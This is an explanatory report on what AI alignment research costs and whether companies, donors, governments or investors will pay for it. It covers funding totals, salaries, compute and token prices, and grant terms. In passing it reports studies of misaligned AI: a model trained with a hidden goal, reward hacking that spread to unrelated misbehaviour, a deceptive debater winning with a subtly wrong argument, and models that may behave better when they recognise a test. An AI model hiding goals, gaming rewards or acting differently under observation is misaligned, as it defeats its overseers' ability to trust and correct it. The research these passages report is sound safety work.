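# Paying for AI alignment research: what it costs, and whether commercial revenue, donors or governments can supply it

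## What is alignment research, and who has paid for it so far?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend and remain open to correction. It began in the 2000s as a branch of philosophy and mathematics, with a couple of small institutes and very little money. Most of it is now experimental. Researchers train models, test them, examine the computations inside them and try to change how they behave. They are most interested in frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which a small number of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make. These companies spend billions of dollars a year on the compute (processor time) needed to train and run them. Alignment researchers therefore need compute and access to the companies' models as well as salaries.

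Published totals for alignment research funding in the same year can differ several times over, because the people counting define the field differently or count the money at different points between donor and researcher.

### What counts as alignment research

In March 2025 Anthropic published a good example of alignment research. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams tried to find out what it was. The researchers were concerned that training might give a model a goal its developers never intended, and that nobody would notice.

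Safety research includes alignment research, but also interpretability (working out what the computations inside a model do), tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of models in use, and safeguards against misuse. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step test attack on a computer network, which no model had done before. That test was important safety research, but it wasn't alignment research, because the model attacked the network on the testers' instructions.

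The boundary is much harder to draw inside the companies. Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. It is now a standard step in building any commercial chatbot. If a count included everything the companies spend on it, that spending would probably exceed all the donations ever made to the field by far, but leaving it out would exclude one of the field's best-known results just because companies adopted it. Filters that stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon are also hard to classify, because they make people safer and are part of the product.

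Universities raise a similar problem. Computer scientists have long studied how to verify that a program does what it should, or how to keep a model reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and some of this work bears on alignment whether or not the researchers think so. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), one of the earliest attempts to total the field's funding, left such work out, partly because the relevance of mainstream computer science is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. It counted only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction or something comparably bad. It also excluded people working on near-term AI policy.

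Other counts include people who work on policy. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on the worst risks from AI. About two thirds of them did technical research and the rest worked on strategy, policy or advocacy, so the total overstates the number of alignment researchers by about half.

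The figures for 2024 depend heavily on what is counted. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) cites an estimate of just over $100 million for global AI safety spending that year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that this one donor committed $168 million in the same year, so the two figures must measure different things. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its $168 million covers security and "fieldbuilding" (training programmes, career support, events) as well as technical safety. For technical safety alone, the donor has given a figure of about $50 million for 2024, while a tally of its public grants database comes to about $28 million.

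### Who does the work, and what kind of money pays for it

AI companies employ their own alignment and safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI also do research, as do startups such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Universities host research groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and several governments now run their own institutes.

The money reaches these places in three forms. Earned revenue is what customers pay for a product. It doesn't have to be repaid, but only an organisation with something to sell can earn it. Investors buy equity, a share in the ownership of a company, and expect to sell it for more than they paid. Venture capital is investment in young companies, made in the expectation that most will disappoint but a few will grow enormously. A grant gives the funder no share and doesn't have to be repaid, though it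 is usually given for a specific purpose. Both donors and governments make grants. A government institute's annual budget works much like a grant, because taxpayers don't expect a profit from it.

AI companies run on investment and revenue, nonprofits mostly on grants, and startups on investment until they have customers. A combined total would mean little because the money comes with different obligations. Goodfire raised $50 million from investors in 2025, about as much as Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in all of 2024. Goodfire has to build a business that can earn its investors a profit, while a nonprofit with a $50 million grant doesn't have to earn its funders a return.

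A dollar also buys different amounts of work at different organizations. AI Impacts put the cost of a safety researcher at an AI company at roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute, and noted that when a poorly funded nonprofit researcher moves to OpenAI, that person's cost in the data rises about tenfold. Several key researchers made such moves around 2016, so the field's measured spending jumped even though the same people were doing the research.

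### Pledged, committed, spent

A pledge is money someone has promised in general. A commitment is money a funder has approved for a named recipient. Spending is money the funder has paid out and the recipient has used. News reports often treat the three as equivalent, but the amounts can differ enormously.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on "AI resilience", society's capacity to withstand harm from AI. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems. The UK grants had recipients, while the pledged sum, though thousands of times larger, covers several causes with no stated amount for alignment research.

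Commitments are firmer, but they still come before the work they fund. In January 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million of commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Counting the full sum toward 2025 would overstate that year's work, because the expansion it pays for comes later. Similarly, in January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, which awarded research grants from it later that year. AI Impacts assumed that the researchers spent none of their grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% after that, because money takes months to pass through university administration.

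Records of spending leave out money that organisations planned around but never received. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and made roughly $32 million of AI safety grants by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to give money back. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from October 2023, estimated the loss across all the fund's causes, not just AI, at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected a year earlier.

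Some money is also counted twice, mainly because of regranting, in which a donor gives to a person or organisation that then chooses the final recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Open Philanthropy can report that money as given, and so can the fund when it passes the money on, so adding their annual totals counts it twice. Government figures can overlap with donors' figures too. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems for 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to donors' totals would also count money twice, because Coefficient Giving and the other backers will include their shares in their own figures. AI Impacts tried to remove such overlaps when the whole field cost less than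 $7 million a year, and admitted that it might not have succeeded.

### The totals from 2014 to 2023

That early count starts in 2014, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million between them. The total roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme, though most of these were tiny. Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical safety group in the world at the end of 2016, with the equivalent of three or four people working full time.

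Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015. Very few philanthropists took the subject seriously then, and there were so few researchers to fund that it paid mainly for training and new research centres, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It soon became the largest funder. AI Impacts had forecast that the entire field would spend $10.5 million in 2017, though it warned that this was a very loose guess. In March of that year, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI alone. It is debatable whether that was alignment funding, because the grant was for general support and OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, was building more capable AI as well as studying how to make it safe.

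The most widely repeated figure for the period is $40 million for 2019, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It covers only donors who identify with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, so it leaves out company budgets and ordinary university research. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because they vary so much from year to year, and added a share of the $30 million a year it guessed smaller donors gave to this and related causes. If the average includes the OpenAI grant, that grant accounts for $10 million of the $40 million. 80,000 Hours called the estimates extremely rough. It also estimated the value of people's time. Some 430 committed members of the movement worked on AI, and at a notional $100,000 each their labour was worth another $43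 million, which roughly doubles the total. 80,000 Hours warned that the $100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated 2020 spending on reducing existential risk from AI at $10 million to $50 million. A range probably reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Hilton later put spending for the same year at around $50 million, the top of Ord's range. Hilton acknowledged that the accompanying headcount was uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500 people, partly because the data might miss organisations or count some people twice.

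Academic economists have since used estimates like this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes catastrophe, quotes Hilton's $50 million and concludes that underinvestment in safety is colossal. In the paper's model, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on assumptions near the low end of the range that AI experts hold. Worldwide, that is trillions of dollars. The conclusion would still hold if the true figure for 2020 were ten times higher, so it depends far more on whether the model is right than on the accuracy of Hilton's estimate.

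By 2023 the field had more than one large donor. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $46 million to AI safety that year, according to its grants database. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. Open Philanthropy's figure was well below that for 2021, when its technical safety grants came to about $82 million, but this isn't good evidence that it was cutting its support, because it often records several years of funding at once. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, for instance, was to last five years, or $2.2 million a year.

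Governments and companies also began announcing funding in 2023. In April the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, more than both of those donors gave that year. In October a group of AI companies announced a $10 million fund for safety research, and OpenAI followed in December with $10 million in grants. The money was paid out over later years. These figures exclude what the AI companies spent on their own safety teams.

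Funding has since grown to a far larger scale. Coefficient Giving alone was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and most of the money from fortunes made at OpenAI and Anthropic is still to come. The question is what alignment research costs at that scale, and whether customers, donors or governments can keep paying for it.

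## What does alignment research cost?

A junior alignment researcher with a compute allowance costs about $380,000 a year at the rates AI companies paid their research fellows in 2026. At Resolution, a new nonprofit with an unusually large grant, the figure is probably around $1 million. Pay and compute make up most of both sums. A project that had to train its own frontier model would probably need hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders can't do some kinds of research unless an AI company lets them, however much money they have.

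### Pay

Alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus started Resolution in 2026, at first under the name Sequent. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a September 2026 advert, lists five salaries for work at its Berkeley office: $236,000, $346,000, $451,000, $670,000 and $930,000. The two lowest salaries usually go to people who can reliably take a well-defined project from start to finish. Leading a larger area with vaguer questions pays about $451,000, and Resolution keeps the top two salaries for exceptional people. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists the same salaries for engineers, with lower pay for the few who work remotely.

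These are very high salaries for a nonprofit. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* offers $120,000 to $190,000, so a scientist at the top of that range would earn almost a quarter more at Resolution's lowest grade. University pay is lower still at the top. In January 2026 UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a research post at its Center for Human-Compatible AI for $124,200 to $156,000, and guaranteed the job for only one year.

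Government institutes also pay less than Resolution. The UK AI Security Institute advertised salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist before he co-founded Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. Pay is a plausible reason, though Irving didn't cite it.

AI companies offer salaries that Resolution can match. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertises $250,000 to $445,000, and the top of that range is slightly less than Resolution pays a research leader. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability* lists another OpenAI post at $295,000 to $500,000. But the companies also give staff equity, which Resolution says it won't match.

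Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much equity adds. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company's average compensation cost in the third quarter of 2026 was $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average covers all staff, from researchers to administrators, rather than alignment researchers specifically, but it is well above Resolution's highest salary. It also leaves out a lot of stock. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, Anthropic would start recording the cost of its restricted stock units, shares that employees earn by staying, only in the quarter when it completed its stock market listing. If it had listed on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for them at once.

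People who joined early have far more at stake. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of Anthropic stock options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026. They had already earned about $73 billion of that, but the other $46 billion depended on their staying at the company. A researcher who left for a nonprofit might therefore have to give up large gains as well as accept lower pay.

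Nonprofits are therefore recruiting against companies whose rising share prices drive up the market rate for pay. Coefficient Giving says it now encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete.

### Compute and tokens

Researchers rent processors, mostly GPUs, to train small models, alter existing ones and study the computations inside them. The cost depends mainly on the size of the model and how many times they have to repeat the experiment. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model ten times larger usually needs about ten times more data to make good use of its size, so training it costs about a hundred times more.

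If a chip rents for $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about 83 hours of one chip's time and cost $250. Training one with ten billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would cost $25,000, and one with a hundred billion parameters on two trillion tokens would cost $2.5 million. A graduate student could afford to run the smallest experiment dozens of times with different settings, but even a sizeable nonprofit would hesitate to run the largest more than once.

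Fellowships show what funders think a junior researcher needs. In three 2026 programmes, a fellow's compute costs about as much as the stipend or more. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 of compute a month, enough to run seven chips continuously at $3 per chip-hour. MATS, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers, gave its autumn fellows $8,000 a month for compute and a stipend of $5,000. At the cheaper end, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* describes a nine-week programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a $10,000 stipend and up to $10,000 of compute.

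Researchers have always paid for tokens to query the models they were testing, but they now also pay for tokens used by AI agents that write code, run experiments and attempt proofs. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Anthropic's list prices in September 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, and $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5. Agents constantly reread their earlier work, but Anthropic charged only $0.25 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.1 had recently processed and stored.

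The cost of running an AI agent depends on how much it reads and writes. With Fable 5.1, an agent that writes a million tokens a day, reads five million new ones and rereads 100 million stored ones would cost $125 a day, made up of $50 for writing, $50 for new reading and $25 for rereading. Running ten of these agents all year would cost about $456,000, almost exactly the salary of one Resolution research leader.

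The cost of a given task is falling. Anthropic says that typical workloads cost about 25% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Token budgets are growing anyway, because cheaper and better agents are worth using for more things. Irving expects strongly diminishing returns from spending more on any one line of research, and so would spread tokens across several lines even if one looked most promising.

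Researchers inside an AI company may get their tokens more cheaply. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so an outsider paying list prices pays several times what the tokens cost the company. But Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it probably loses a sale when its own researchers use some, which makes their cost advantage smaller than those figures suggest.

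Some donors may start to buy compute themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has advertised for a *Program Officer, AI Resources*, ideally with experience of negotiating deals for compute capacity and tokens. A large foundation might get better prices than a small research group, although the advert doesn't mention any deal at lower prices.

### Security and overhead

AI companies sometimes keep their newest models from the public for months. An independent group that wants to study one during that time has to convince the company that nobody will steal or misuse it. That means employing security engineers and restricting which staff and computers can access the model. Resolution expects some companies to refuse access to groups that haven't invested heavily in security.

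There is no standard price for such security, but much of the cost is the same for a small group as for a large one. Five security engineers on Resolution's middle grades, at $346,000 to $451,000 each, would cost $1.7 million to $2.3 million a year before any equipment. That is about $29,000 to $38,000 per person for a staff of 60, but around $300,000 or more per person for a group of six, which could easily double the group's budget. Resolution gives this as one reason for building one large organisation instead of several small ones.

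Overhead covers the remaining costs, such as offices, insurance, management and recruitment. Resolution provides health insurance, a pension contribution of 4% of salary and help with visas. FAR.AI pays for travel and equipment and serves lunch and dinner at its Berkeley offices.

Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a September 2025 grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years, which allows a rough check on how far total costs exceed salaries. FAR.AI's advert puts its staff at "30+". Divided among 30 people, the grant is about $320,000 per person per year, while FAR.AI's best-paid research scientists get $190,000. Overhead explains only part of the difference, because the grant was also meant to pay for new staff, a governance team, and an internship and fellowship programme.

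### Three budgets

OpenAI's 2026 safety fellowship pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides up to $15,000 of compute a month. It runs for 21 working weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026), so the stipend comes to $80,850. Compute for the slightly less than five months comes to at most about $72,000, which brings the total to up to about $152,000 per fellow. Over a full year, the same rates would give $200,200 in pay and up to $180,000 in compute.

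That leaves out mentors' time. If a mentor cost as much as the average Anthropic employee, roughly $640 an hour, two hours of mentoring a week would add about $27,000. Anthropic pays its own fellows at the same rates for four months, or about $127,000 each, and says over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, committing $160 million to the nonprofit Resolution. Of this, $108 million is firm and includes a small budget for regranting. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

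Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. The cost per person depends on how long the money has to last, which neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has announced. Coefficient Giving's other recent grants suggest two or three years. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, will get $68 million over three. The table shows the annual cost per person if Resolution had its full staff from the first day.

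| Length of grant | $108 million, 80 staff | $108 million, 40 staff | $160 million, 80 staff | $160 million, 40 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $675,000 | $1.35 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 3 years | $450,000 | $900,000 | $667,000 | $1.33 million |
| 4 years | $338,000 | $675,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |

Resolution still has to hire these people, so it will have fewer staff on average and more money for each. If it grew steadily from 10 people to 60 over two years and stayed at 60 for a third, it would employ staff for a total of 130 person-years. The firm part of the grant would then provide about $830,000 per person-year, and the full grant $1.23 million. With average pay of $400,000 a year, salaries would take $52 million. That would leave $56 million of the firm part for everything else, or $108 million of the full grant if Resolution met the conditions for the rest.

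When it launched, Resolution planned to raise $100 million to $150 million and to prepare to raise at least ten times more if it could show that it was exploring many lines of research successfully. It expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which requires a huge number of tokens. It also thinks that one large organisation can raise such sums more easily than a collection of small ones.

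At Fable 5.1's list price, $1 billion would buy 20 trillion tokens of output. Shared among 80 people over three years, that is about 230 million tokens per person per day, more than a thousand times what anyone could read. Spending that much makes sense only if machines can check most of the results. This is a large part of why Resolution favours theory, where a computer can check proofs and researchers can discard the failed ones without reading them.

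**A new frontier model.** Some projects would need to train a frontier model from scratch, for instance to test whether different training data would produce safer goals at full scale. Companies rarely publish the cost of a single model, but Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That covers several models, failed attempts, small experiments and the staff's own use of Claude. If one model accounted for a tenth of the total, it would have cost about $600 million, nearly four times Resolution's entire grant. The grant would cover five days of Anthropic's total spending on this compute.

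A donor with $600 million would still have trouble. Anthropic's equivalent spending a year earlier was $1.2 billion, so a budget based on last year's prices for a frontier model could be several times too small by the time the project began. Anthropic also bought much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Taking a model that anyone can download and changing only the last stages of its training is much cheaper, but researchers can't use this approach to test ideas about the earlier stages.

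### What money alone can buy

Irving describes three ways to learn about AI systems more capable than today's. Researchers can study the most advanced existing models, design small experiments that reproduce a problem expected in larger models, or write a mathematical model of the future system. These approaches need very different resources.

Theory needs people and, increasingly, tokens. Some useful experiments have needed only people, with no frontier model. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers, to learn whether a person could supervise a more knowledgeable AI by having two AIs argue. Barnes found that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, because neither debater could find the mistake. Irving says researchers still have no good solution to this problem.

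Money can buy nearly everything that theoretical research needs, but experienced researchers are scarce. Resolution says that a shortage of people who could help found new organisations already limits how much funders can spend, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

Experiments on small or freely downloadable models are the easiest alignment research to pay for. Anthropic found that a model trained in environments where it could cheat for reward also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and the UK AI Security Institute did similar work on models that anyone can download. Any group with a competent engineer and a few thousand dollars of compute could attempt something comparable. But small models may not have the problem that researchers most need to study. Irving points out that even current frontier models lose track of an adversarial argument after a couple of exchanges,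 so researchers can't yet observe how a far more capable system would behave in a long argument.

Researchers can buy only some kinds of access to existing frontier models. Anyone can pay for tokens and test how a public model behaves, but examining a model's internal computations or studying it before release usually requires the company's permission. OpenAI's fellows get credits to query its models but no access to its internal systems, even though OpenAI is paying them. A group can pay for the security a company demands, but the company can still refuse access. Resolution warns that in some cases the company may not be the only one deciding who gets access.

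Research that changes how frontier models are trained depends most on the companies. OpenAI's alignment researchers can train its models with new methods and help put the successful methods into the versions customers use. An outsider can't do this without permission or enough money to build a rival model. Resolution hopes to find methods that work in theory or in small experiments, then persuade the companies to try them on their own systems. Irving accepts that Resolution won't see much of how those systems work, so the companies would have to do the final tests themselves.

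## What do investors, donors and governments each ask in return?

A company that pays for alignment research gets only part of the benefit. If it publishes a way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method for free, and many of the people the method protects will never have bought anything from an AI company. Investors want a share of future profits, so they have little reason to pay for benefits that go to everybody. Donors and governments can pay for such benefits, but they attach their own conditions.

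### Why companies stop too soon

Something is a public good if nobody can stop others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example and contrasts it with club goods such as academic journals, which many people can read at once but only if they subscribe. A published safety method is a public good. A company could keep the method secret, but then the method wouldn't protect anyone who uses or is harmed by other companies' models.

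An example with invented figures shows the effect on spending. Suppose there are five AI companies of equal size, and each safety research project costs $10 million. The companies do the best project first, and each project prevents half as much harm as the one before. Half of the harm would fall equally on the five companies, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the other half on people outside the industry. All five companies can use the results, whoever pays.

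| Project | Harm prevented in total | Saving to all five companies | Saving to one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120 million | $60 million | $12 million |
| Second | $60 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| Third | $30 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| Fourth | $15 million | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Fifth | $7.5 million | $3.75 million | $0.75 million |

A company acting alone would pay for only the first project, because the second costs $10 million and would save the company only $6 million. If the five companies shared the cost, they would pay for three projects, though society would do best with four. The three projects that a lone company leaves out would cost $30 million and prevent $105 million of harm. Even the first project might not happen, because all five companies may wait for a rival to pay. A company gains $2 million after costs if it pays for the project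 itself and $12 million if a rival does. Blomquist and colleagues point out that countries can free-ride on each other's safety spending in the same way.

This problem is smaller when one company dominates, because a company with the whole market to itself would pay for three of the four projects without any agreement. But even a monopoly wouldn't pay for the fourth, because too much of the benefit goes to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. For instance, if someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer doesn't.

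The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), competing firms tend to underinvest in safety in industries with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and products that become more useful as more people use them. AI has much in common with these industries, but the report found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

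*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* draws on an analysis by the economist Charles Jones to suggest that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. That is roughly $300 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, even without counting future generations. The estimate depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes, which nobody has measured, so it is better evidence that the funding gap is large than a guide for setting budgets.

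### What customers will pay for

Companies pay to prevent harm that would reduce their sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay the provider for a safer model or train the model further on its own data.

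In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents is b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data, b is the cost when n is 1, and β measures how easily the AI learns. If β were 0.5, halving the cost of accidents would take four times as much data, and halving it again would take sixteen times the original amount. At some point, adding more data costs more than it saves by reducing accidents.

Competition encourages the agencies to spend on safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Together, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because in the main version of the model it isn't liable for accidents and benefits from safety only through the access fees it negotiates with the agencies. If higher fees gave it half the value of an improvement, it would stop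 investing once another dollar of safety training produced less than two dollars of value. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard raises safety investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and any case where more safety training makes an AI less useful, so it is most relevant to ordinary failures that customers notice. A bank will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete its records or leak account details, and for documents that satisfy its regulator. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that an AI built five years from now won't deceive its developers. Some research serves both customers and long-term safety, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did when it made chatbots easier to sell.

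The size of this demand probably depends on who the customers are. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects market demand for safety and security to depend partly on how AI companies make money. A company that sells to hospitals, for instance, probably has more reason to invest in reliability than one that sells advertising.

Exploratory research is the hardest kind to fund because its costs come before anyone knows whether the idea works, and other people get much of the benefit if it does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants are essential for this reason. It also suggests that governments could make AI companies buy insurance from an insurer that the companies own jointly, or from one that the insurance industry runs jointly. Such an insurer would gain from research that reduced accidents at any of the companies, so in the example above it would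 have reason to fund three projects instead of one.

### What venture investors need

Walker's *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (2026) covers software companies that raised money in the six months to July 2026. The median company raised $4.1 million in a seed round, usually the first large one, and $14.4 million in a Series A, the next round. Founders typically sold 18% of the company in each round. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), which covers US startups of all kinds, gives medians of $3.0 million for seed rounds and $19.4 million for Series A rounds in the first half of 2026.

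In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that they took an average of 83 days to decide on a deal, including 118 hours of checks and calls to ten references. The investors considered about 100 companies for each one they backed.

Investors also want some control. Angel Capital Association (2021) lists common terms, including board seats, rights to information about the company and an agreement that the company owns the founders' inventions. Investors usually also get a liquidation preference, so if the company is sold cheaply, they get their money back before the founders get anything. Gompers and colleagues found investors relatively unwilling to negotiate over this or board control. They also cite research showing that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive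 when they go public.

CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) shows how heavily a venture fund relies on a few big wins. In its simplified example, a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Sixty return nothing, 25 return $1.8 million each, ten return $5 million each, four return $18 million each and one returns $50 million. That adds up to $217 million, although the article gives the total as $260 million. The best five companies return $122 million, while the other 95 together return $95 million, the same amount the fund invested in them. If the $217 million came back after ten years, investors would earn about 8% a year before fees.

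Real funds have been just as lopsided. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reports data from an investor in hundreds of funds, in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds lost money on their investments more often than good funds did, but their big wins were much bigger. Dixon works for a venture firm, which has an interest in making large risks look wise. The CFA Institute concludes instead that investors gain more by avoiding failures and paying lower prices than by looking for extreme winners, though the fund in its example would only break even without such winners.

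Nobody can reliably pick the winners in advance, so each company has to look as though it could become one. Suppose a fund pays $4.1 million for 18% of a startup and hopes to make 50 times its money, or $205 million. If the startup sold the typical share of itself in each of Walker's four later rounds, the fund's stake would shrink to about 11%. The company would have to be worth about $1.9 billion for the fund to reach its target.

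This rules out many useful businesses as well as research with nothing to sell. A firm that made a profit of $5 million a year auditing AI models would be a success by most standards. But if it sold for ten times its annual profit, the fund's 18% stake would bring in $9 million, only about twice what the fund paid. The early-stage investors whom Gompers and colleagues surveyed wanted 7.5 times their money on average.

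Startups also have to grow quickly enough to raise the next round. Walker discusses an investor who turned down a company with $1.5 million in annual revenue, heading for $5 million the following year, because those figures weren't good enough for a Series A. Walker thinks the decision was reasonable for that investor but says other funds might gladly take such companies. An alignment team that expected to spend three years on a question before selling anything would have a much harder time raising money.

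### How grants and internal budgets differ

A charitable donor rarely gets a board seat, so its main hold over a research group is whether it renews the grant. If the grant isn't tied to one project, the group can change direction when an idea fails. When a private foundation funds an organisation that isn't a public charity, US law requires the foundation to get regular reports and a written promise to repay any money spent on anything other than the grant's purpose. An organisation that does the agreed work but finds nothing doesn't have to repay the grant.

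Governments fund research through grants, which support work the researcher proposed, and contracts, which buy something the government has specified, such as a set of tests. Researchers can usually publish the results of a grant, but a contract may restrict publication, especially where security is involved. Under US law, universities, nonprofits and small businesses can generally keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, though the government gets a free licence. According to PitchBook-NVCA, the United States has renewed its research funding for small businesses through 2031.

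Inside an AI company, a research leader may need only an executive's approval. The company owns the results and decides what to publish. It can move the staff and compute to something else at any time, although big companies may be slow to do this. Kling's *Start-ups as Experiments* quotes three researchers who found that large corporations often struggle to end failing experiments. Kling thinks governments are even worse at it.

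The table compares the usual terms. The venture sizes are the 2026 medians above. The entries for grants and internal budgets are rough because practice varies a lot.

| | Venture investment | Charitable grant | Government grant or contract | Company's internal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | $3–4 million at seed, $14–19 million at Series A | From a few thousand dollars to tens of millions, rarely more | Often hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars | Whatever executives approve |
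| Time to decision | About three months | Weeks to months | Often six months or more | Days to weeks |
| Duration | One to two years per round, with a sale or listing within about ten | One to three years, sometimes five | Often three years | Until the company's plans change |
| Control | Board seats and special voting rights | Agreed purpose, and the decision to renew | Agreed budget or a list of things to deliver | Managers can redirect the work |
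| Publication and intellectual property | Company owns the results and may keep them secret | Researchers usually publish and keep their rights | Grantees usually publish; contracts may restrict it | Company owns the results and approves publication |
| Reporting | Regular accounts and board meetings | Yearly or final report | Technical and financial reports, sometimes audits | Internal reviews |
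| If the project fails | Investors have first claim on what is left | No repayment, but perhaps no renewal | No repayment of a grant; the agency may refuse to pay for undelivered contract work | Staff move to other projects |

### One study, four funders

A hypothetical team of ten wants to spend three years studying whether models that appear aligned in tests are also aligned in real use. A model might behave better in tests because it recognises them, or because real users ask for things the testers didn't think of. The team would measure how often several models misbehave in standard tests, in tests disguised as ordinary work, and in records of real use. It would then check whether the test results predict behaviour in real use, and repeat the comparison as new models came out.

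With average pay of $250,000, compute worth $180,000 and overhead of $70,000, each person would cost $500,000 a year, which is between the costs per person at FAR.AI and Resolution. The team would cost $15 million over three years.

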